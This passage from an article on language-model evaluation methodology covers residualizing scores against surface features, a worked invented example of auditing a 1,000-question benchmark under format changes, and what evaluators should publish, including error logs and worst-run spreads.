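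2. Otherwise, train a simple model to predict the labels from surface features alone. If its AUC is below 0.65, stop. If not, take the items it gets wrong as the test group.
3. Stop unless surface features explain at least 5% of the variation in the raw score, and its AUC is at least 0.03 lower in the test group than overall.
4. Subtract the predicted part. If the adjusted score's correlation with the surface prediction is at most 0.05, claim only that little linear correlation with that prediction remains. Other surface effects may persist.
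5. Claim an improvement in the test group only if the 95% interval for the change in AUC lies above zero.

Without suitable pairs, there are four possible outcomes: no usable test group, a refusal at the third step, no demonstrated gain, or a gain in the test group. If there is a gain, the evaluator has to report it together with the change across all items. The adjusted score never replaces the raw one.

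The results show why this last condition is needed. On answers drawn from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the adjustment raised the AUC in the test group from 0.706 to 0.882 but lowered it across all items from 0.932 to 0.836. Overall AUC fell in every such setting where the test group improved. An evaluator who published only the test-group figures would be presenting the adjustment as an improvement even though it made the score worse overall.

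Weon and Kang also tested the option on pairs of solutions, one correct and one faulty, to 353 programming problems. They wrote versions of both solutions with added comments. As the scorer, they used a reward model, which is trained to predict which response people prefer.

| Comparison | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers correct code without comments to faulty code with them | 50.7% | 58.6% |
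| Prefers correct code with comments to faulty code without them | 61.5% | 55.0% |

The adjustment reduced the advantage that comments gave. But the average of the two rows rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%, so the model was still poor at recognising correct code. The adjustment also did not carry over reliably to three new kinds of edit. It reduced the effect of one, overcorrected another and made the third worse.

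Like the six-point gate, the rule depends on its thresholds. Weon and Kang report seven gains without paired edits, but only two would remain if the whole interval, not just the best estimate, had to meet every threshold. Some harmful adjustments also pass all the checks that come before the subtraction. In simulated data where quality and surface features had a correlation of 0.8, adjustment reduced the AUC from 0.933 to 0.737, and the checks did not flag the problem for a score that depended strongly on surface features.

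Residualization is therefore useful for showing where a score is vulnerable, but unsuitable for improving the headline figure. A hand audit is safer for improving the figure, because people judge the answers directly instead of guessing their quality from their form.

### An invented run of 1,000 questions

In an invented example, an evaluator gives a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions and wants to know whether the score would hold if the model had to write its own answers. Before the run, the evaluator sets a margin of ±2 points.

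**Reading the answers.** The harness marks 700 answers correct and can't read 60. The score depends on how the unreadable answers count:

700 / 1,000 = 70.0% if they are wrong

700 / 940 = 74.5% if the harness excludes them

The parse rate is 94%, just below the 95% that G1 requires. The raw outputs show that the model put these 60 letters in bold, which the extractor didn't expect. The evaluator corrects the extractor and re-scores all 1,000 stored outputs. It now reads every answer, and 42 of the 60 match the key:

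(700 + 42) / 1,000 = 74.2%

If the hand audit had come first, about 14% of the failures (42 of 300) would have been right answers that the extractor had missed, and the readers would have spent their time on a fault that a script could fix.

**Auditing the marks.** People read 200 passes and 100 failures without seeing the marks. They find that 10 of the passes are wrong and 2 of the failures are right. Weighting both groups by their real size gives

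0.742 × 190/200 + 0.258 × 2/100 = 0.7049 + 0.0052 = 71.0%

**Changing the format.** The evaluator removes the options from every question and runs the model again. The logged prompts confirm that the options are gone, and all the questions still make sense without them. An LLM judge marks 672 of the written answers correct. The model was right only in the multiple-choice version on 130 questions and only in the open-ended version on 60, so the gap is

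(130 − 60) / 1,000 = 7.0 points

and its standard error is

√(190 − 70² / 1,000) / 1,000 = 1.36 points

The 95% interval is 7.0 ± 1.96 × 1.36, or about 4.3 to 9.7 points. The 90% interval runs from 4.8 to 9.2, far outside the margin. An evaluator who stopped here would call the score condition-dependent.

**Auditing the new marks.** The LLM judge is a different scorer, so it needs its own audit. Of 200 passes, 4 are wrong. Of 100 failures, 15 are right, mostly because the judge rejected correct answers in unfamiliar wording. The corrected score is

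0.672 × 196/200 + 0.328 × 15/100 = 0.6586 + 0.0492 = 70.8%

| | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after repairing the extractor | 74.2% | 67.2% | 7.0 |
| Score after the hand audit | 71.0% | 70.8% | 0.2 |

The multiple-choice scorer gave too much credit and the judge gave too little, and together these errors produced nearly all of the seven-point gap.

**Adding up the uncertainty.** It is tempting to call the score robust now, but the corrections come from small samples. For a score p, with a share w of sampled passes that are wrong and a share r of sampled failures that are right, the audit's standard error is

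√(p² × w(1 − w) / 200 + (1 − p)² × r(1 − r) / 100)

This gives 1.20 points for the multiple-choice score and 1.35 for the open-ended one. The choice of questions adds roughly the 1.36 points from before, so the standard error of the corrected gap is about

√(1.20² + 1.35² + 1.36²) = 2.26 points

The 95% interval is therefore 0.2 ± 4.4 points. The 90% interval, used to test equivalence, runs from about −3.5 to +3.9. It extends past the margin on both sides, so the evaluator can't call the score robust. It also includes zero, so there is no evidence that the score depends on the format, and the verdict is unresolved.

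An unresolved verdict should come with a plan for resolving it. Here the evaluator could improve the judge's instructions and have people read all 2,000 responses, which would remove the audits' sampling error and settle the gap for these 1,000 questions. A claim about similar questions would be harder to support, because the 1.36 points of error from the choice of questions alone makes the 90% interval ±2.2 points. Correct marks would probably show that fewer than 190 answers really changed between formats. If the corrected gap stayed at 0.2 points, that number would have to fall to about 115 for the interval to fit inside the margin. Otherwise, the evaluator would need more questions.

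### What to publish

Someone who wants to check the verdict needs more than the final percentage. A report should include:

- the raw score next to every repaired or corrected one, with the counts behind each
- the prompts, settings, stored outputs and scorer versions
- the size of each hand audit, what the readers could see, and the errors in both directions
- every planned check, marked as passed, failed or not run, with its threshold
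- the margin, the interval and the verdict for each change of conditions, and the date when the evaluator fixed the margin
- the spread between repeated runs, including the worst one
- a log of the errors the evaluators found in their own work

The worst run matters because averages can hide it. In the ComtradeBench experiment by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924 over 50 runs each. GPT-5 scored zero in at least one run, while Haiku never fell below 0.787. But GPT-5 reached 0.9 more often, in 72% of runs compared with Haiku's 60%. The better choice depends on how much damage a single bad run can do.

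Li and colleagues propose eight fields for the error log. Each entry records the fault's label and type, how and when someone found it, which results it affected, and how it appeared in the reported numbers. It also records whether the fault was there from the start or came from a repair, what fixed it, how much the main result changed, and whether any of the problem remains.

Describing how the fault appeared in the results shows readers what they would otherwise have believed. In an early version of the team's test, the software listed the stereotypical sentence in CrowS-Pairs as the correct answer. Mistral chose the stereotype almost every time and scored 99%, which looked like near-perfect fairness.

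Li and colleagues consider an entry impossible to audit if it lacks either that description or the change in the result. Their own printed log of 11 entries falls short of this standard because they shortened both fields to save space. They plan to release the full version with the code.

The log for the invented run would need three entries. The extractor missed letters in bold, which lowered the multiple-choice score from 74.2% to 70.0%. The multiple-choice scorer marked too many wrong answers as correct, and the audit reduced the score from 74.2% to 71.0%. The judge rejected correct answers in unfamiliar wording, and the audit raised the open-ended score from 67.2% to 70.8%. The first fault is fixed, but the other two remain in the scorers because the audit corrected only the totals.
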